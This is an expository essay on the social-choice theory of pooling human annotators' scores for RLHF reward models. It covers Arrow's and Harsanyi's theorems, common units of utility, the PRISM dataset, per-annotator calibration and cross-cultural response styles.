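Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, advise engineers to choose a rule by asking which comparisons between people they can defend, and to state the answer in the design specification. One of their examples is a grid operator who must limit how much power small producers feed into the network. If the producers all have identical rooftop panels and the same tariff, losing a unit of output plausibly harms each of them equally, and the operator can minimise the total loss. If the operator can't verify how much each producer minds losing output, Hall and colleagues recommend the Nash product, with a complete cut-off as the benchmark.

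A language model has no equally obvious benchmark. A refusal to answer is one candidate, but some annotators will prefer a refusal to certain responses. The Nash product does not rank options that someone likes no better than the benchmark, as d'Aspremont and Gevers note in their review.

### Arrow's theorem with rankings and with scores

A developer who distrusts comparisons between people might prefer a rule that uses each annotator's scale only to learn about that annotator. Arrow's theorem sets a limit on such rules. When there are at least three options, these are the five conditions that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy together:

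- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The overall ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- The rule's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the overall ranking always follows.

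Majority rule fails because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence. With R among the candidates, Q beats P by seven to six, but if the developer removes R, P beats Q by three to two. Independence matters in RLHF because, as Dai and Fleisig describe it, the possible responses form an infinite space from which annotators see only samples. Under a rule like Borda, the ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developer happened to sample.

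Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still applies when people give scores, which contain more information than rankings, unless the scores are also comparable between people. Under independence, the ranking of P and Q can depend only on the two scores each person gives them. A suitable slope and offset will turn any two different scores into any other two numbers in the same order. For example, multiplying by 99 and subtracting 593 turns 7 and 6 into 100 and 1. A rule that is unaffected by each person's slope and offset must therefore treat a 7 and a 6 the same as a 100 and a 1. This means it can use only the order of each person's scores, so Arrow's theorem applies.

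d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) remark in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that comparing the sizes of one person's gains requires at least three numbers from that person. But independence allows only two at a time. The Nash product avoids the impossibility by adding a third number, the benchmark. Hall and colleagues describe this as a partial form of independence, in which the ranking of two options may also depend on one fixed outcome.

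### The axioms that single out the sum

If people's units are comparable, some rules keep full independence without a dictator. In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that with at least three options, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that ranks the options for every possible table of utilities and satisfies four axioms.

- Independence: the ranking of two responses depends only on the scores for those two. Without this axiom, a developer could first divide each person's scores by that person's range, and a change in the scores for a third response could then reverse the ranking of the other two.
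- Strong Pareto: if nobody scores X below Y and somebody scores it above, X ranks higher, and if everyone scores them equally, they tie. Some rules that sound fair violate this axiom. Hall and colleagues show that minimising the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, can select an outcome that is worse for everyone. It would prefer a response that gets two 3s to one that gets an 8 and a 9.
- Anonymity: exchanging two people's scores doesn't change the ranking. Without it, one person's points could count for more than another's, as they do when some annotators supply more labels.
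- Invariance to separate offsets and a common slope: this is the property proved above for the sum. It rules out maximin, which satisfies a weaker version of the Pareto axiom but depends on levels.

The proof, adapted from an argument by the mathematician John Milnor, shows why these axioms leave no alternative. Suppose two annotators give X a 7 and a 2, and give Y a 4 and a 5, so both totals are 9. Anonymity, together with independence and Pareto, means that it doesn't matter which person gave which score, so we can write each pair in increasing order, as (2, 7) for X and (4, 5) for Y. Invariance lets us subtract a different amount from each position, as long as we subtract the same amounts from both responses. Subtracting 2 from the first position and 5 from the second leaves (0, 2) for X and (2, 0) for Y. These are the same pair in increasing order, so X and Y must tie.

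Repeating these steps works for any number of annotators and any two responses with equal totals. If one response has a higher total, lowering all its scores by the same amount until the totals match gives a response that ties with the other. The Pareto axiom ranks the original above this lowered version, so the original must also rank above the other response.

Hall and colleagues credit d'Aspremont and Gevers, along with 1980 work by the economist Kevin Roberts, with a version that doesn't require anonymity. It uses a weaker Pareto axiom, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option, and adds continuity, which prevents a tiny change in the scores from reversing a clear ranking. Continuity also matters in practice because annotators' scores are noisy. The only rules left are weighted sums, in which each person's score is multiplied by a fixed, non-negative weight. A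 dictatorship is the special case in which all but one of the weights are zero. Equal weights require a separate argument, such as anonymity, and the weights could instead reflect how many people each annotator represents.

The invariance axiom is the most disputable of the four. Someone who can compare gains but not levels has little choice but to accept it, because a rule that depended on levels would use information they lack. But if levels are also comparable, the axiom requires ignoring available information. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledged that this axiom builds in the sum's insensitivity to how utility is distributed. They also thought that once someone allows comparisons between people, it is natural to allow comparisons of both gains and levels.

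Allowing both makes many more rules possible. According to Hall and colleagues, Roberts showed that under their axioms the rules are then the mean plus a term that depends on how far each person is from the mean. One example, for a number γ between 0 and 1, is

(1 − γ) × mean + γ × lowest score

Suppose two annotators score one response 9 and 2, and both give another a 5. The mean favours the first response, by 5.5 to 5. With γ = 0.5, this rule favours the second, by 5 to 3.75. Choosing γ = 0 is then a moral judgment that the distribution of utility doesn't matter, and the lack of information no longer justifies it. Roberts (2006) later argued in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even with comparisons of both kinds, the feasible rules still have to ignore a range of distributional issues.

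The theorem therefore gives limited support to averaging as developers practise it. When different people score different responses, and there is no good reason to expect their offsets to balance, averaging relies on level comparability, so a developer in that position can't justify the sum by saying that levels aren't comparable.

### Where a common unit could come from

None of these theorems shows that people's units are in fact comparable. In their review, d'Aspremont and Gevers say that whoever applies the framework must first choose comparable utilities for everyone, that others may reasonably reject that choice, and that the theory can do little to settle the dispute.

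Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply what the earlier work took for granted. They look for a change to outcomes that can be described without mentioning anyone's preferences and that raises everyone's utility by the same number, whatever the starting point. In their simplest example, one more unit of a certain good always adds 1 to each person's utility, so the good provides a common unit. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, must add up the utilities.

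For annotators, a delay before the response appears could in principle play this role. If waiting ten seconds lowered each person's score by one point, whatever the response, one point would equal ten seconds of waiting for everyone. If it lowered one annotator's score by one point and another's by three, dividing the second annotator's scores by three would put both on the same scale. This is only an illustration, because the theorems apply to outcomes that can vary continuously, and the wording of a response can't.

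Caradonna and Raines don't claim that equal numbers of units represent equal amounts of feeling. An annotator in a hurry may mind a ten-second wait much more than someone with a free afternoon, but measuring utility in seconds treats the wait as equally bad for both. People may also share more than one possible unit, and different units can lead to different rankings. They show that three rules all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the common unit they use: the sum defended by the economist John Harsanyi, the sum of scores each divided by its owner's range, and the Nash product. Choosing among those units requires a further economic or moral argument.

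## Grounds for giving everyone's points equal weight

The theorems behind the utilitarian sum assume that utilities are already in comparable units, so a developer who averages scores still needs a reason to give one annotator's point the same weight as another's. The reason might be empirical, if observation can show that the points measure equal amounts of something, or it might be a moral principle about how to treat people who disagree.

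### Robbins's objection and the replies

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that economists cannot establish as fact that one person's gain is larger than another's. An observer can see what two people choose, and each can report their own feelings, but no observation shows whose gain is larger, so anyone who claims to know is making a value judgment. According to *Values in Economic Science*, one of the main innovations of the New Welfare Economics, a school that emerged in 1939, was to eliminate these comparisons, as Robbins had recommended.

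Robbins's claim was narrower than people often assume. An article in Mises Wire argues that he never called comparisons of utility between people meaningless. This concession is more credible because the article presents the Austrian school of economics as rejecting such comparisons outright, and a defender of that school would gain from having Robbins as an ally. In his 1938 article, later reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

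Averaging can therefore still be defended as a policy, even if Robbins's argument is right. *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Drakopoulos, 1989) describes one group of economists who agreed that the comparisons are normative but still accepted them as a basis for policy. A developer could likewise argue that counting everyone's points equally is fair. But fairness requires treating people equally, and there are several ways to do that. Giving each annotator one vote is another, and in the five-annotator example it makes P win instead of Q. The developer therefore has to explain why fairness means giving equal weight to points in particular.

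Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's utilities. In a dictionary entry, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. Everyone makes comparisons like this. He suggests that a person's utility depends on their situation and on characteristics such as their genes, education and experience, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Person i's utility in situation A is then V(A, Rᵢ), where Rᵢ lists that person's characteristics and V is the same function for everyone. We know little about V, so we will make mistakes when we compare people, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless.

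Nobody could learn V from people's choices alone, because doubling V for everyone with a certain set of characteristics would not change their choices. Harsanyi also accepted that some comparisons may be impossible. If a group claims to love an esoteric form of abstract art that he does not enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether their enjoyment is great or they are deceiving themselves. He thought such cases rarely affect important decisions. Annotators' disagreements about humour or tone seem more like the abstract art case than the ordinary pleasures and calamities that he thought we can compare.

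Another reply is to find a natural unit of feeling. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out that this method assumes such an increase is worth the same to everyone. On that assumption, people who notice finer differences gain more from the same improvement. If annotators' points were units of this kind, the annotators who notice the finest differences would have the most influence.

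### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi conceded in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities had not withstood criticism from Pareto's followers. His own argument starts from choices under risk.

Expected utility theory describes how a rational person ranks gambles. It has four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness). If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is better than B and another is worse (continuity).

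Together, the axioms let us measure utility with probabilities. If an annotator likes P best and R least, we can set the utility of P to 1 and of R to 0. The utility of Q is then the probability p at which the annotator is indifferent between getting Q for certain and a gamble that gives P with probability p and R otherwise. The utility of any gamble is its expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

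The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms.
- The social ranking of gambles, which says which are better overall, also satisfies them.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high socially, and if someone also finds it better, it ranks higher. This is the Pareto condition.

The conclusion is that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with positive weights:

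W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The social scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The aim is to find x, the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

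1. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the Pareto condition makes the two tosses equally good.
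2. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut regardless, the Pareto condition makes these equally good too. Let w be the social utility of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has social utility aw. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has social utility sv, where v is the social utility of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann.
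3. The social utility of each toss is its expected value, so ½x + ½ × 0 = ½aw + ½sv. Therefore x = aw + sv.

The sum comes from the arithmetic of probability. The proof assumes that Ann and Bob can receive any combination of fruit, but annotators who judge a response all judge the same text. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, but then the weights may not be unique. For instance, if the three annotators who prefer P have identical utilities, only their combined weight matters.

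Critics have challenged the premises. If P and Q have equal social utility, the theorem implies that a policy that gives P half the time and Q the other half is no better than one that always gives Q. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the independence premise in 1967 because giving each person a chance can seem fairer. The Pareto condition also seems too strong when people have false beliefs. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes, but their empirical beliefs don't deserve the same deference. On this view, the theorem would apply better to annotators' scores for tone than to their scores for medical accuracy.

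### Why the weights stay open

The weights w and v in the fruit example are moral judgments. To find w, someone must decide how good it is for Ann to get what she likes best while Bob gets what he likes least. The premises require both weights to be positive, and the case where both people get bananas shows that the weights must add up to 1. But the theorem allows 0.9 and 0.1 as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

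If we treat the five annotators' scores as expected utilities, the theorem rules out R, since all five prefer Q to R. The theorem doesn't settle the choice between P and Q, which depends on the weights.

Equal weights need another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, which says that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose one person is at level m and another at level n. Exchanging their levels must leave the total unchanged, so

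u_Ann(m) + u_Bob(n) = u_Ann(n) + u_Bob(m)

Rearranging shows that going from m to n adds the same amount to Bob's utility as to Ann's. Since this holds for any two levels, their utilities can differ only by a constant, which cancels when we compare outcomes. Everyone's utility is then on one scale, so we can add the utilities without separate weights.

However, applying the principle requires knowing when Ann and Bob are at the same level, which is a comparison between people. For annotators, a developer would have to know when one person is as well off with P as another is with Q. Assuming that equal scores mean equal levels would be circular, because the argument was supposed to justify comparing the scores.

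Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem contains comparisons between people. John Broome argued that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey argued that they follow from it. Jacob Nebel holds that neither is true, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with him. Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if they made quantitative comparisons, even without enough facts to make them objectively, much as a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. A developer who averages scores acts as if everyone's points had equal weight. Harsanyi's argument supports acting on some set of weights, but not specifically on equal weights.

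### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, based on what a rational, sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. As each person, the observer would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and would rank gambles on that person's behalf as the person does. Harsanyi identified moral preferences with this observer's preferences. The observer faces a gamble over identities, so under expected utility theory they should maximise the average of the utilities they would have as each person.

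An observer choosing between P and Q for the five annotators has a 3/5 chance of being someone who prefers P by one point and a 2/5 chance of being someone who prefers Q by seven. If everyone's points have equal weight, Q's expected advantage is 2/5 × 7 − 3/5 × 1 = 2.2, which equals the gap between the means.

The equal chances give every person equal weight, but they don't show how much a point matters. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the observer must first place the ends of each person's scale on the observer's own scale. If the top of Ann's scale is at t and the bottom is at b, an outcome with utility a for Ann has utility

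b + a(t − b)

for the observer. The distance t − b acts as Ann's weight. To find it, the observer must judge how much better it is to be Ann with her favourite outcome than Ann with her least favourite, compared with the same difference for Bob. Imagining oneself in other people's places is a vivid way to think about the comparison, but the observer still has to make it.

John Rawls used a similar device to defend a different rule. His observer chooses by maximin, without using probabilities, and so protects whoever is worst off.

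### Whether expected utility measures welfare

Even if everyone's utilities were on one scale, their sum might not measure total welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised this objection to Harsanyi. The utilities in his theorem represent how people rank gambles, while utilitarians want to add up how well off people are. Two people might each have 5 units of well-being, or one might have 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 either way, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is 2√5 (about 4.47) in the equal case and √10 (about 3.16) in the unequal one.

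People with a utility function of this shape are also cautious about gambling with their own well-being. Such a function fits all of Harsanyi's premises, but the resulting view is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone doesn't establish utilitarianism, but they think it matters because it shows that the right attitude to risk within one life determines the right attitude to inequality between lives.

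One way to complete Harsanyi's case is to argue that a gamble is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. This would make utility a linear function of well-being. But it implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all is just as good as keeping it, which Broome finds implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support, since their version of the theorem requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out among the possible attitudes because it is symmetrical.

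Greaves argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't refer to one exact quantity. People could say that someone was better off, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was twice as large as another. Similarly, a box that is "twice the size" of another might have twice the height or twice the volume. If she is right, Harsanyi proposed a reasonable way to make the word precise, and the objection that his utilities don't match real quantities of well-being is a dispute about language.

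Her reply helps Harsanyi more than it helps someone averaging scores, because defining utility as the numbers revealed by gambles doesn't make a rating one of those numbers. The economist Arthur Pigou also pointed out, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), that the satisfaction someone gets from something isn't always proportional to how strongly they wanted it. An annotator may give flattery a high score because it is appealing, but benefit little from it.

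### Scores and choices between gambles

Some alignment researchers cite Harsanyi to justify training models on average utility. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover a population's average utility from pairwise votes. In an appendix, they state Harsanyi's theorem with the added premise that the social ranking treats users symmetrically, and conclude that the sum of individual utilities is the only acceptable rule. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities apply to definite outcomes, while Harsanyi's theorem is about gambles.

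The symmetry premise yields equal weights only if the utilities already share a unit. Aouad and colleagues get a shared unit by assuming that the random variation in people's choices has the same distribution for everyone. A person then picks the better option about 73% of the time when the utility gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. People who choose more consistently therefore count as having stronger preferences, but an annotator may be consistent because they read carefully rather than because they care more.

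Scores from 1 to 10 don't come from choices between gambles either, though a developer could check whether the scores agree with such choices. If scores of 7, 6 and 1 for P, Q and R are expected utilities, the annotator should be indifferent between getting Q for certain and a gamble with a 5/6 chance of P and a 1/6 chance of R. A cautious annotator might refuse the gamble unless the chance of P was at least 19 in 20, which would make the step from Q to P much smaller than it is in the scores. Harsanyi describes a simpler test, in which an annotator who prefers Q to a coin toss between P and R reveals that the step from R to Q is larger than the step from Q to P.

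If scores fail these tests, averaging can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose users often send an ambiguous request. One model guesses what they mean, and everyone scores its response 10 when the guess is right and 1 when it is wrong. Another model asks a clarifying question, which everyone scores 5. If the guess is right half the time, the guessing model averages 5.5 and gets the higher reward. But every annotator might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of a 10 or a 1. Training on the mean would then favour a model that everyone likes less. This couldn't happen if the scores were expected utilities, because an annotator who preferred the question would have scored it above 5.5.

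Asking annotators about gambles would correct the spacing between each person's scores, although the questions are harder to answer. It still wouldn't determine how much weight each person's scores should get, because each annotator would choose between gambles over their own outcomes.

Harsanyi also endorsed an argument without gambles, first developed by the economist Marcus Fleming in 1952. Its main premise is that when two outcomes differ only in their effects on two people, the situation of everyone else doesn't affect which outcome is better. With at least three people and some technical conditions, the social ranking again follows the sum of people's utilities. But these utilities are measured in steps that someone has already judged to be morally equal, such as a little apple for Ann and a little banana for Bob. An annotator who gives a response a 7 hasn't compared that response with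 anyone else's gain, so the argument doesn't apply directly to scores.

### A common unit

In the simplest example that Caradonna and Raines give of a common unit, there are two goods, and person i's utility is

uᵢ = vᵢ(x₂) + x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each good. The first good is the common unit, while the function vᵢ can differ from person to person. Economists call utilities of this form quasilinear. Suppose a change in the second good raises Ann's utility by 4 and lowers Bob's by 2. Ann would give up as much as 4 units of the first good for the change, and Bob would need 2 units to make up for it. The total rises by 2 units of the first good.

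The unit can be a physical good or any other adjustable change, as long as more of it is always better for every person and adding the same amount to two options never reverses anyone's preference between them. For people who follow expected utility theory, a shift in probabilities can meet both conditions. This suits a language model, because the probability of each response can vary continuously.

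Suppose again that the five annotators' scores are expected utilities. Moving ten percentage points of probability from R to Q raises the expected score by 0.5 for each of the three annotators who prefer P, and by 0.6 for each of the other two. If that shift is the unit, a point is worth 1/0.5 = 2 units to each of the three and 1/0.6 = 1.67 units to each of the two. Different shifts give different results:

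| Shift used as the unit | Gain for each of the three | Gain for each of the two | Total in favour of P | Total in favour of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points to Q, all from R | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6.0 units | 23.3 units |
| 10 points to Q, 7 from P and 3 from R | 0.08 | 0.67 | 37.5 units | 20.9 units |
| 8 points from R, 7 to Q and 1 to P | 0.41 | 0.41 | 7.3 units | 34.1 units |

All five annotators welcome every one of these shifts, so each can serve as a common unit. But P wins when the second shift is the unit. That shift barely helps the three annotators who prefer P, so each of their points is worth many units. According to Caradonna and Raines, Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open because there are many shifts of this kind that everyone welcomes, and each implies a set of weights.

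Relative utilitarianism divides each person's scores by the range of that person's scores, then adds up the results. This corresponds to measuring utility in units of one particular shift in probability. Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over sums of money, where everyone agrees on the best and worst prizes. If the unit is a shift of probability from the worst prize to the best, those prizes are the same number of units apart for everyone, so adding utilities in that unit gives everyone's full range equal weight.

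Nash welfare uses a proportional change, which multiplies the probability of every prize except the worst by the same factor and reduces the probability of the worst prize to compensate. Each person's expected gain over the worst prize grows by that factor, so its logarithm rises by the same amount for everyone. The logarithms are then in a common unit, and adding them gives the Nash ranking.

Caradonna and Raines prove that when a group's preferences vary enough, the only common units are shifts, proportional changes and combinations of the two. They see this as an answer to critics who call the choice of expected utilities arbitrary, because most other ways of numbering the same preferences have no common unit. The result doesn't address Sen and Weymark's concern about welfare, because a common unit doesn't measure feeling.

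Some groups have no common unit. If P and Q were the only possible responses, any shift towards one would be worse for someone, so no shift could serve as a unit. The units in the table exist only because the annotators also scored R, which nobody ranks first. Adding or removing a response that has no chance of winning can therefore change which comparisons a developer can justify.

Choosing between valid units can involve the kind of value judgment Robbins described. Averaging the raw scores amounts to choosing the unit in the last row of the table, because the shift in that row adds the same 0.41 points to everyone's expected score. A developer defending the average on these grounds would have to explain why probability taken from R should be split seven to one between Q and P.

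## Testing whether annotators use the scale alike

A common unit is useful to a developer only if each annotator's scores can be converted into it, and that requires knowing how each annotator uses the scale. The usual measurement model treats annotator i's score for a response x as

sᵢ(x) = bᵢ × qᵢ(x) + oᵢ + noise

Here qᵢ(x) is the underlying quality of the response as annotator i perceives it. The slope bᵢ is the number of points the annotator gives for one unit of quality, and the offset oᵢ is how high their scores sit overall. Noise covers slips, moods and anything else that would lead the same person to give a different score on another day. *Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022), a study of recoloured photographs, describes differences in both offset and slope. One participant may score every image lower than another, and two participants who perceive the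 same difference between two images may report gaps of different sizes.

### Strong feeling, habit or exaggeration

A developer sees only the scores. If an annotator felt twice as strongly about every response but had half the slope, the scores would be exactly the same:

(bᵢ/2) × (2 × qᵢ(x)) = bᵢ × qᵢ(x)

Collecting more scores from that person doesn't help, because every one of them fits both descriptions equally well.

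In the five-annotator example, two people give Q a 9 and P a 2, and those scores fit at least three explanations. They may find P much worse, which is a reason to count the full seven-point gap. They may use both ends of the scale for everything, including things they hardly care about, which is a reason to count fewer points. Or they may mildly prefer Q and have noticed that a wide gap moves the mean further, which is a reason to change how the developer collects scores.

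If a developer also assumes that every annotator judges the same quality, so that qᵢ(x) is one number q(x) for everybody, they can compare slopes by checking how far each person's scores move when q(x) changes. This assumption is reasonable when annotators rate whether a medical dose is correct. But when they rate how much they would like to receive a response, it implies that they all want the same thing, which removes the conflict the developer was trying to weigh.

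### Scores from 1,500 people

Studying scale use requires many scores from each of many people, and a record of who gave each score. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected such data in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 1,396 of them talked with language models. Each participant wrote a prompt, saw up to four responses from different models, and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that they wouldn't tie later scores to earlier ones. The conversation then continued with the model that had the highest score. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses from 21 models.

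Participants received no guidelines on what makes a response good, and the instructions steered many conversations towards values and controversial subjects. The scores therefore mostly record what people want. Kirk and colleagues chose scores over rankings partly because scores can show how strongly someone prefers a response, but they acknowledge that scores are harder to compare between people.

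The scores bunch at 50 because some people left the slider where it started. They also bunch at 1 and 100, which could come from strong feeling, habit or exaggeration. For the first responses in a conversation, most participants' scores centred on the middle of the scale or slightly above it, and spanned more than half its length.

To test how much the pooling rule matters, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by several rules, including mean score, mean score after normalising each person's scores, and share of comparisons won. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable, but the order in the middle depended on the rule. Differences in how people use the scale can therefore change the order of closely matched models even when they don't change which model is clearly preferred.

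One weakness of PRISM as a test of scale use is that participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely scored the same response. Someone with a low average may be harsh, or may have asked questions that the models answered badly. Some prompts did coincide, such as those from seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed among people with matching prompts, so the choice of subject doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

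### Fitting a line to each annotator

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, estimates a slope and an offset for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, which is everyone who gave at least six scores. A reward model trained on the pooled preferences supplies the underlying quality:

score = slope × predicted reward + offset + noise

Ordinary regression can fit this line separately for each person, but a line fitted to six or ten scores is unreliable. Raj therefore uses shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the average for the population:

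shrunk slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × population slope

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

The variance τ² measures how much true slopes differ between annotators, and V measures how uncertain this annotator's own estimate is. V falls when the annotator gives more scores or when the responses they score differ more in predicted reward. As V falls, ω approaches 1 and the annotator's own estimate gets more weight. Offsets have a similar formula.

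In PRISM, the estimated variance of offsets is 115.7, a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, and the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 23.5 points. For an offset, V is therefore roughly 23.5² divided by the annotator's number of scores. An annotator with six scores gets ω = 0.56, so an offset 20 points above the population's shrinks to about 11 points above it. With fifty scores, ω is 0.91 and the same offset shrinks to about 18 points above.

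Raj tested the method by repeatedly hiding a fifth of each annotator's scores and predicting them from the rest. The error below is the root mean squared error, which is in points on the slider and gives more weight to large misses than to small ones.

| How the score is predicted | Error on hidden scores |
|---|---|
| Reward model, uncalibrated | 27.13 |
| One common line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 |
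| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.58% compared with the common line. When Raj hid whole conversations, so that the fit couldn't use other scores from the same conversation, the reduction fell to 5.88%. Annotators differ in a stable way, but a typical prediction is still wrong by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale.

Most of the gain comes from offsets, since adjusting only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for only the slopes. Offsets cancel out of the comparison when the same people score every response, so the adjustment that most improves prediction often doesn't affect which response wins. Offsets do matter when different people score different responses. If offsets have a standard deviation of 11 points and three people score each of two responses, with no overlap, offsets alone give the difference between the two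 means a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The small gain from slopes doesn't show that slopes are nearly equal. A slope can improve a prediction only as far as the predicted reward matches the annotator's tastes, and this reward model picked a new participant's preferred response only 64% of the time. Raj also tested the method on PluriHarms, a dataset of 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people across 150 prompts. There, adjusting slopes or offsets alone made predictions worse than the common line, while adjusting both reduced the error by 9.66%.

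Demographics explained little of the variation. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and offset remained, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance in offsets. A developer who adjusted scores by demographic group would therefore miss nearly all the differences between individuals.

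### Why better prediction doesn't settle the weights

These results concern which scores a person is likely to give. If one annotator gives a 9 and a 2 out of strong feeling and another gives the same scores out of habit, the same fitted line can predict both equally well, so its accuracy is no evidence about whose points should count for more.

Suppose the pooled reward is the mean of the five annotators' scores, which is 5.0 for P, 7.2 for Q and 1.8 for R. Fitting a line that relates each person's scores to these means gives a slope of 0.99 for the three who prefer P and 1.01 for the two who prefer Q, with offsets close to zero for all five. By this test, everyone uses the scale alike. But the fit treats the disagreement about P and Q as noise around a shared opinion, and it would give the same result whether the seven-point gaps came from strong feeling or from habit.

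The fit can also mislead in the other direction. If the pooled reward doesn't follow an annotator's unusual tastes, their slope will be flat even if they feel as strongly as anyone. Raj attributes most of the variation in PRISM slopes to differences in values between annotators rather than noise in their ratings. If that is right, making everyone's slope equal would change how much their values count as well as correct for how they use the slider.

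Recalibrating with a positive slope also cannot change the order in which a reward model ranks responses for one annotator. The model identified the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs whether Raj used the common line or the shrunken ones. The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of annotators.

### Response styles across cultures

Psychologists have studied scale use for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. They use the term "response style" for a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the question, such as preferring the ends of the scale or the middle.

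In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (1995), Chen, Lee and Stevenson examined how 5,162 high-school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. The Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans, and the American students chose the extremes more often than any other group. Using many questions helps separate habit from feeling, because someone who gives extreme answers to all of them probably doesn't feel that strongly about everything. The differences between countries were generally small, though, and didn't alter comparisons of the countries' average answers.

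Differences in how groups use a scale can also depend on how many points it has. *Effects of Culture and Response Format on Extreme Response Style* (Hui and Triandis, 1989) compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic recruits to the US Navy. The Hispanic recruits chose extreme ratings more often on a five-point scale, but not on a ten-point one. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction estimated on one scale will suit another.

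The small differences between countries are little reassurance, because individual habits largely cancel in an average over a thousand students. A reward may depend on three annotators, one of whom may use the scale very differently from the other two.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can measure these habits more directly with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people or situations. Every respondent rates them on the same scale they use for themselves. Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in their ratings should come from how they use the scale.

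King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, even though Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for decades. Respondents also rated how much say the people described in several vignettes had. The person with the least say lacked clean drinking water, couldn't vote and suffered in silence, yet more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves below that person. When King and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, the Mexican respondents ranked higher than the Chinese respondents.

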